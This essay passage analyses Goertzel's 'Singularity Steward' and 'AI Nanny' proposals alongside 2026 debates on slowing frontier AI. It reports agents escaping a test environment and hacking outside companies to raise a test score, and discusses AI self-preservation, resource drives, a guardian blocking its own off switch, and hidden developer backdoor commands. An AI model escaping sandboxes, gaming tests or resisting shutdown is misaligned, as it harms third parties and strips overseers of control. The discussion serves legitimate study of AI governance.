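The first route resembles the cultural change Goertzel had dismissed, but he thinks AI could make it possible. Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen and others had written about a "Global Brain", a distributed mind that people and computers might form through communication technology. Goertzel calls any such collective mind a "Mindplex". In his version, the Global Brain Mindplex, an AGI would gather the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into deeper ones and feed these back to people, whose new thoughts it would then gather in turn.

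Goertzel proposes making this system the Steward. It would draw on humanity's collective thoughts and feelings, and might help create the good institutions that people had failed to create by themselves. Its goal would be to advocate Voluntary Joyous Growth while preventing a premature Transcension.

This doesn't remove the political problem, because somebody still has to build the Mindplex. Goertzel says it would take people with a lot of money, great creative ability and "genuinely broad-minded positive ethical intentions", and hopes that such a group will emerge. A power bloc could build one instead. The Steward is also supposed to wait for most people to agree to a Transcension, and the design undermines this check because a Mindplex that sends ideas to everyone, and has the job of advocating one philosophy, could produce that agreement itself.

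### A public that wants guarantees

Goertzel also has a tactical reason for caution, since public opposition could stop a Transcension. He points out that the US government had outlawed many kinds of stem cell research, and that lawsuits had plagued Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. He argues that if a slightly different Transcension is nearly as good and far more people would accept it, researchers should pursue it because it is more likely to happen. His example is Voluntary Joyous Growth with every possible effort made to let people go on living on Earth as they do now if they want to.

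People would presumably want a guarantee that they could do so, and Goertzel doubts that anyone could give one. He sees three options:

- lie, and tell people they have the guarantee
- try to persuade them that the rewards justify the risk, given the other dangers they face
- launch the Transcension against most people's will

Goertzel opts for persuasion because it respects people's freedom to choose. He is optimistic about it, since people have eventually embraced nearly all technologies, often after some scepticism. But people could try most of those technologies and then change their minds, which they couldn't do with a Transcension. Goertzel also doesn't say what supporters of a Transcension should do if the public listens carefully and still refuses.

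The Steward's code would require a vast majority to agree before a Transcension, but Goertzel sets no such condition for switching on the Steward itself, even though it might read everyone's thoughts.

### The five-step plan

The essay ends with a plan for choosing between the two kinds of AI:

1. Research AI below human level, along with other Transcension technologies, as rapidly, intensely and carefully as possible.
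2. Present the findings to the public, and educate as many people as possible so that they can help to judge.
3. If self-modifying AGI then seems "too scary", build a Steward, quite possibly a Global Brain Mindplex, try to keep politics from sabotaging it, and continue Transcension research very slowly.
4. If the dangers seem acceptable compared with other dangers, create AGIs as fast as possible, teach them an ethical system and build abstract principles into their design.
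5. In either case, hope for the best.

Steps 3 and 4 use different tests. Suppose the research indicated a 20 percent chance that self-modifying AGI would destroy humanity and a 30 percent chance that people would do so with other technologies. A 20 percent risk of extinction is surely "too scary", so the choice under step 3 is to build the Steward. But 20 percent is lower than 30 percent, so the choice under step 4 is to launch the AGI. Neither test includes the risk from the Steward itself, which might turn out to be a tyrant.

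Earlier in the essay, Goertzel suggests a clearer rule. He writes that the Steward may well be the best option if researchers can't quickly enough develop a confident, fully worked-out theory of what happens when an AGI repeatedly improves itself. This puts the burden of proof on those who favor the self-improving AI. Nobody has such a theory in 2026, so the case for the guardian is stronger under this rule.

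Goertzel's plan also leaves open who decides. He hoped for "the collective wisdom and feeling of a broad group of human beings" and opposed leaving the matter to one person or a tiny team. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard favoured an American-style democratic process, but Goertzel wasn't sure that was the best approach and put the question off to another essay.

This omission is worse because Goertzel wants the research done quickly, in case people get nanotechnology and radical genetic engineering first, but public education takes time. Research on AI also brings the dangerous kind of AI closer, so people could face the decision before they are ready to make it.

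### Slowing AI by law

Something like this happened in 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies involved, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. A kind of self-improvement had begun, with humans still taking part, and the public had never had a chance to choose it.

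An accident had made the issue urgent. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Simon Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

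In September Amodei went further and called for slower progress. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's weak models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. Goertzel had also wanted experiments on moderately intelligent AIs before anyone made a decision, but he wanted them done fast because he feared other technologies. Amodei wants more time because the AIs being studied are themselves becoming dangerous.

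On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block their training or release.
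- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

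This plan would do part of the Steward's job with laws and inspectors. It would watch a handful of companies instead of everyone on Earth, and wouldn't interfere with their employees' brains. Courts and voters could also correct it, whereas people might find it very hard to correct a Steward that treats opposition to the established order as a threat. But the plan would cover much less. Testing for biological risks might stop an AI from helping someone to make a plague, but the plan would do nothing about a person who made one without an AI's help. It also couldn't bind China. Amodei would rely on export controls and tighter security to keep Chinese companies from catching up.

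OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, was published the same day and is closer to the Steward's limited intelligence. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Goertzel wanted to cap the guardian's intelligence and have it suppress its rivals, while OpenAI would cap every system. But OpenAI's limits would change over time, and developers could pass each threshold by showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

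Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say in the published principles what evidence would convince it of this, just as Goertzel doesn't say what evidence would count as "too scary".

Critics have focused on who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei complained about. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei answers much of this in his November plan. He would give the government power to block models, and he says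 nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, makes nearly the opposite objection. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, because large companies can absorb the costs and startups can't. He also said it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Exempting those models would ease the burden, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. Goertzel had made the same point about safeguards, which a single technology that escapes them may be enough to defeat.

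In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore (2026) took up the question Goertzel had put off. She proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would give ordinary people a say without an AGI to merge their thoughts, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

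As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

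Goertzel (2026) criticized the call to slow down in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. He agreed that the risks were real and that developers were taking too little care, but thought the sincere worry was mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. Although he had hoped in 2004 for a small group with the right intentions, he now argued that everyone has good and evil tendencies, so it is wrong to conclude that AGI must be put in the right hands.

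## From the 2004 guardian to the AI Nanny

By September 2011, Goertzel had come to support building a guardian. He wrote in *H+ Magazine* that he had been moving "gradually and reluctantly" toward the idea of building a mildly superhuman AI to protect people from themselves and their technology. The AI would do this only temporarily, as a nanny watches over children until they grow up, while people worked out how to create a superintelligence that is good for them.

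Goertzel judged that nobody had any idea how to build a self-improving AI that was sure to stay friendly, and that the problem was well beyond near-future science. His 2004 rule had been to turn to the Steward if people didn't develop a theory of self-improvement they could be confident in quickly enough, so this judgment favored the Steward.

Goertzel still disliked the idea of an AI Nanny. He called himself a rebel who hates bosses. He said he would not have written the article at 22, when he was more of an idealist, but at 44 he had come to accept compromise. He compared the Nanny to government, which he also finds offensive but considers better than rule by gangs of armed thugs.

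The alternatives seemed worse to Goertzel. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted to give up only certain dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this without a Nanny. Bill Joy and the environmentalist Bill McKibben wanted a much broader halt. Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity and continue. His friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, thought machines would inevitably make humanity obsolete and encouraged people to see this as desirable.

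### What the Nanny would do

Goertzel describes a general class of systems, not a specific design. The Nanny would be perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would also control a massive number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in homes and buildings. It would choose the actions that it calculated would best achieve a set of built-in goals:

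- avoid changing these goals
- avoid changing its own intelligence rapidly
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
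- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misinterpreting its goals

Much of this comes from the Steward, but the Nanny has more physical power and a time limit.

| | Singularity Steward (2004) | AI Nanny (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A bit above human | Perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes |
| Self-improvement | Only to meet an external threat | Strong inhibition against rapid change |
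| Means of control | Mass surveillance, possibly brain scanning | Mass surveillance and a massive number of robots |
| Human life | Roughly as now, with less disease and hunger and longer lives | No disease, involuntary death or practical scarcity |
| Majority opinion | A vast majority must agree to a Transcension | A strong majority can rule out any action |
| End of its rule | When the Steward and a vast majority agree | Within 200 years |

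The Nanny's time limit fixes a weakness of the Steward, which might never have agreed to a Transcension. But the Nanny's instructions require only that its successor be more intelligent, so it might not be good. The instructions also conflict with each other if a strong majority opposes the handover in year 200.

Goertzel calls the number 200 somewhat arbitrary, and he doesn't apply the limit consistently. If people learned to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, he accepts that they would have to wait another 180, although "within 200 years" would allow an earlier handover. If they still hadn't learned after 200 years, he suggests launching the Nanny again.

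The comparison with apes is also hard to reconcile with "mildly superhuman". Apes can't check their keepers' reasoning, and people would be in much the same position when they tried to tell the Nanny that it had misunderstood its goals.

### A way for the Singularity not to happen

Goertzel presented the idea to an academic audience in a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that superintelligence will probably arrive within centuries unless something prevents it. In *The Singularity*, his reply to the symposium, Chalmers calls anything that could prevent it a "defeater". Situational defeaters are catastrophes and limits on resources. Motivational defeaters arise when humans or AIs could create more intelligent systems but aren't interested or decide not to. Chalmers thought that if no Singularity came in the next few centuries, a motivational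 defeater would be the most likely reason.

Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, offers the Nanny as a plausible example. People might become so afraid of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology that they build an AI to stop anyone from developing them further. This version could either delay the Singularity until people understand it better or prevent it forever. The difference matters for Chalmers's argument, because a superintelligence delayed by 200 years could still arrive "within centuries". Only a permanent Nanny, or one that people kept relaunching, would clearly defeat his prediction.

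### The case for building one

A permanent Nanny would also go against Goertzel's own case, which the 2011 article sets out in five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, people can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
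4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a positive Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technologies is undesirable.

The fifth is a value judgment. Goertzel considers the other four likely but not certain.

Goertzel's claim that nobody can halt technology is hard to square with his account of how a Nanny would come to power. He says either one party would have to install it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they do now. He finds both conceivable and expects cooperation to become easier once leaders see the danger. But governments that could agree to put an AI in charge of the world could perhaps agree to restrict a few dangerous technologies instead. Goertzel could answer that restrictions would need constant enforcement, while governments would only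 have to agree on a Nanny once.

The growth in destructive power is easier to accept, though people don't always use the power they have. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, point out that knowledge of many very dangerous technologies is already public and that terrorist groups make little use of it. They think this is mainly because people in these groups usually can't turn cutting-edge science into working systems. They admit that nobody can say how much protection this gives.

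Goertzel's view of surveillance is mixed. To show that a Nanny is feasible, he cites David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, which argues that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. People would then have the information they need but would struggle to make sense of it. In a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) says that intelligence agencies collect far more video and audio than they can usefully scan, and that it is unclear how much narrow AI will help. AI can now process text, sound and video in bulk without being anything like a Nanny, so his doubt about narrow AI looks weaker than it did.

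Secret work on advanced AI may also be easier to spot than Goertzel feared. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which fairly modest surveillance might detect.

### Is a Nanny easier to build?

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because if a Nanny were as hard to build as a reliably good superintelligence, people might as well build the superintelligence. Goertzel finds it "wholly implausible" that the Nanny is harder. A self-improving AI would have to keep its goals while becoming massively more intelligent than its makers, and he thinks some uncertainty about whether it would do so will almost surely always remain. He considers the Nanny "merely" a very difficult engineering project.

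The main objection, which an entry on the AI risk forum LessWrong attributes to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, is that programming a safe Nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a Friendly AI. For example, the Nanny has to abolish disease and also prevent dangerous technologies, but the same laboratory methods can produce a vaccine or a plague. To decide what to allow, it would need a good grasp of what people value and how much risk they would accept, as would a Friendly AI. The Nanny avoids only the problem of keeping its goals through radical self-modification, so it is much easier to build than a Friendly AI only if that problem makes up most of the difficulty.

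Sotala and Yampolskiy are similarly doubtful. They say the Nanny's goals would have to be precise enough for it to stop other AGIs without harming human interests, and they can't tell how much easier such goals are to specify than those of an AGI that acts freely. They conclude that the Nanny "seems to have promise" but may not work. It isn't among the proposals they consider most promising, which include regulation and confining AGIs.

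Goertzel concedes that the difficulty of turning an AGI into a Nanny depends on the type of AGI. He thinks it would be fairly easy with one that had explicit goals, like OpenCog, the open-source successor to Novamente. It might be much harder with one that closely copied the brain, because its designers would have a weak understanding of how it worked. Developers of today's leading models also understand only part of what goes on inside them, although these models are not copies of the brain.

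Even if the premise is true, a Nanny still has to arrive before a dangerous superintelligence, which may be much easier to build than a good one. Goertzel and Pitt call it "unclear" whether a Nanny is easier to create than an AGI that improves itself dramatically and unpredictably. They imagine one team working on a Nanny while another hurries to launch a Singularity, each with its own version of the same software.

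### The race against ordinary AI

Chalmers turns this into an objection Goertzel had not considered. He argues that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because its makers need to both build the AI and make it a reliable guardian. By the time they have a Nanny at one level of intelligence, somebody else will probably have an ordinary AI at the next level up, and the Nanny will be obsolete.

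The size of the gap depends on how long the extra work takes and how fast ordinary AI is improving:

levels behind = extra years needed for the Nanny ÷ years per level of progress

If the extra work takes four years and ordinary AI gains a level every four years, the Nanny arrives one level behind, as in Chalmers's example. It arrives two levels behind if a level takes two years, and eight levels behind if a level takes six months. Faster progress makes a Nanny seem more urgent but less likely to be strong enough.

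This undermines a reply Goertzel gave in 2011, when critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself. He told them to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, but the comparison works only if the Nanny is more intelligent than everything it supervises.

A Nanny project could close the gap by working faster than everyone else. If its rivals need ten years to reach a given level, and a Nanny at that level would take them 14, the project must work 1.4 times as fast as they do to finish at the same time. Chalmers considers a worldwide Manhattan Project with far more resources than any competitor, but doubts that countries could coordinate it. More money also may not speed up the work enough, as the experts Goertzel surveyed in 2009 suspected.

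Legal limits like those Amodei proposed in 2026 would also help, by slowing the competition and so lengthening the time per level. But governments that could hold back ordinary AI long enough to build a Nanny would have less need of one.

Chalmers may overstate how quickly a Nanny becomes obsolete. He doesn't say how large a level is. A Nanny that controlled the world's robots and surveillance systems might defeat a slightly more intelligent AI running in one data centre, but it would have to gain that control first. Chalmers also warns that a single rogue project that broke away before the Nanny was finished could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried to build one. He still thinks the idea deserves serious consideration.

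### What could go wrong once it is running

Goertzel had already answered several other objections in 2011. One was that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals exactly, so it might interpret them in ways its makers never intended and then refuse correction. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He relies on the Nanny's goal of staying open to the possibility of error, but admits that it might misinterpret that goal too. He also says that people should get a feel for the system before giving it too much power. That would catch some mistakes, but a Nanny might behave differently once it ran the world.

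Others asked why the Nanny wouldn't replace its goals with selfish ones. Goertzel replied that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument to him in 2002 about an AI devoted to human welfare. Goertzel rejected it then, but he was talking about an AI that, unlike the Nanny, would rewrite itself without limit.

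Steve Omohundro's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the Nanny's goals changing. He argued that most advanced AIs will try to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Goertzel called Omohundro's paper "an instant classic" but said its arguments were mainly evolutionary. He thought they applied to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no such rivals unless someone secretly built one or aliens arrived.

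But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on rivals. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, extra resources are useful for nearly any set of goals, and an AI that survives is more likely to achieve them. A Nanny with no competitors could still use more computers to cure diseases, and it couldn't cure any if people switched it off. Goertzel also instructs it to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its goals, which would include a reliable off switch. In 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked outside companies to get a higher test score, and they didn't need an equal rival to do so.

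Goertzel returned to the argument in 2015 with better replies. He pointed out that nobody knows what proportion of likely AIs would have these drives. He also argued that people will build and teach real AIs, so they will not be random picks from all possible minds. He suggested that in a struggle between superintelligences, the winners might be those that didn't care about preserving themselves and were free to create very different successors. These are reasons to doubt that every AI will seek power, but they are less reassuring about the Nanny, which its makers would design to pursue fixed goals and keep control for up to 200 years.

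The builders might also cheat by adding a secret command that makes the Nanny obey only them. Goertzel answers that if others suspected this, they would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password, which gives the developers a reason not to add the command. This is a weak safeguard, because a Nanny that obeyed its developers could protect them, and honest developers would have trouble proving that no password existed. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is better, but it aggravates Chalmers's problem because rivals could copy the work and leave out the restrictions.

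Finally, Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody will notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny takes over, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

### Looser forms of guardian

Other proposals would give parts of the Nanny's job to less powerful systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the researcher Carl Shulman's idea for AI inspectors that help enforce treaties between countries. An inspector could have unlimited access to a country's secrets but could report only violations. This would help with checking compliance, one of the hardest parts of an AI treaty, without putting an AI in charge of the world. Governments would still have to decide how to respond to violations.

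Goertzel and Pitt favor a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct any member that began to misbehave. They concede that this would fail if one AGI suddenly became far more intelligent than the others while its ethics changed. A single Nanny avoids that danger by preventing rivals, but it has no equals to correct it.

### Goertzel on slowing and centralising AI

Goertzel didn't commit to the Nanny. Five months after the *H+ Magazine* article, Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why an AI Nanny couldn't work, but asked how it could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. They set the idea aside and recommended developing advanced AGI "sooner not later".

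They meant this as a way to keep progress slow. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same AGI design would take longer to develop in 2012 than in 2022. An early start would give researchers more time to work out the ethics as they went along. If they waited, somebody less concerned with ethics could use much better hardware to rush ahead. But early success can also attract money and speed up hardware development. The AI boom has led companies to spend enormous sums on chips and data centres.

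Goertzel and Pitt also thought governments were very unlikely to ban AGI. They used the term "AGI Sputnik" for an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AI was coming. Until then, they argued, governments would be unable to separate AGI research from the useful narrow AI that businesses and armies depended on. Afterward, AGI would look too valuable to give up, and countries that continued would gain an advantage over those that stopped. A failed ban could be worse than none, because it might leave the field to rogue nations. ChatGPT's release in 2022 was probably the closest event to an AGI Sputnik so far, and no major power has banned AGI research since.

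In 2015 Goertzel still defended the Nanny. He thought the chance of AGI killing everyone was "not that high", and the chance of it saving people from terrorists using other advanced technologies was "pretty high". He admitted that a Nanny would in a sense be a police state, but believed that compassion and material abundance would make it very different from historical ones. He also thought a Nanny might emerge almost by itself as various groups built AI-powered monitoring across the internet for their own purposes. He wrote that his argument was not "bulletproof", but he thought it had fewer holes than Bostrom's.

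Much of the same review weighs against a Nanny. Bostrom had suggested that a safe international project might need to isolate its scientists from the outside world, and Goertzel objected to trusting a small elite. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called this "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few in charge. Critics could ask the same about whoever builds a Nanny. Goertzel preferred open-source development, which he expected to produce many AGIs that would balance one another, whereas a Nanny would have to stop any AGI that might rival it.

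He had also become less confident that an AI's goals determine what it does. He wrote that a real OpenCog system would be guided by its formal goals but not rigorously driven by them, and that it could redefine them over time. He was arguing against people who want to guarantee that a superintelligence keeps its original goals forever, but the point also applies to the Nanny, which might never hand over control if it redefined its goals.

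By 2026 Goertzel was attacking Amodei's call for a slowdown as partly self-interested and elitist. This fits his long-standing distrust of small groups that want to control AGI, but it doesn't show whether he would still defend the AI Nanny, since he could oppose a slowdown run by companies and governments and still want an AI to impose one later.
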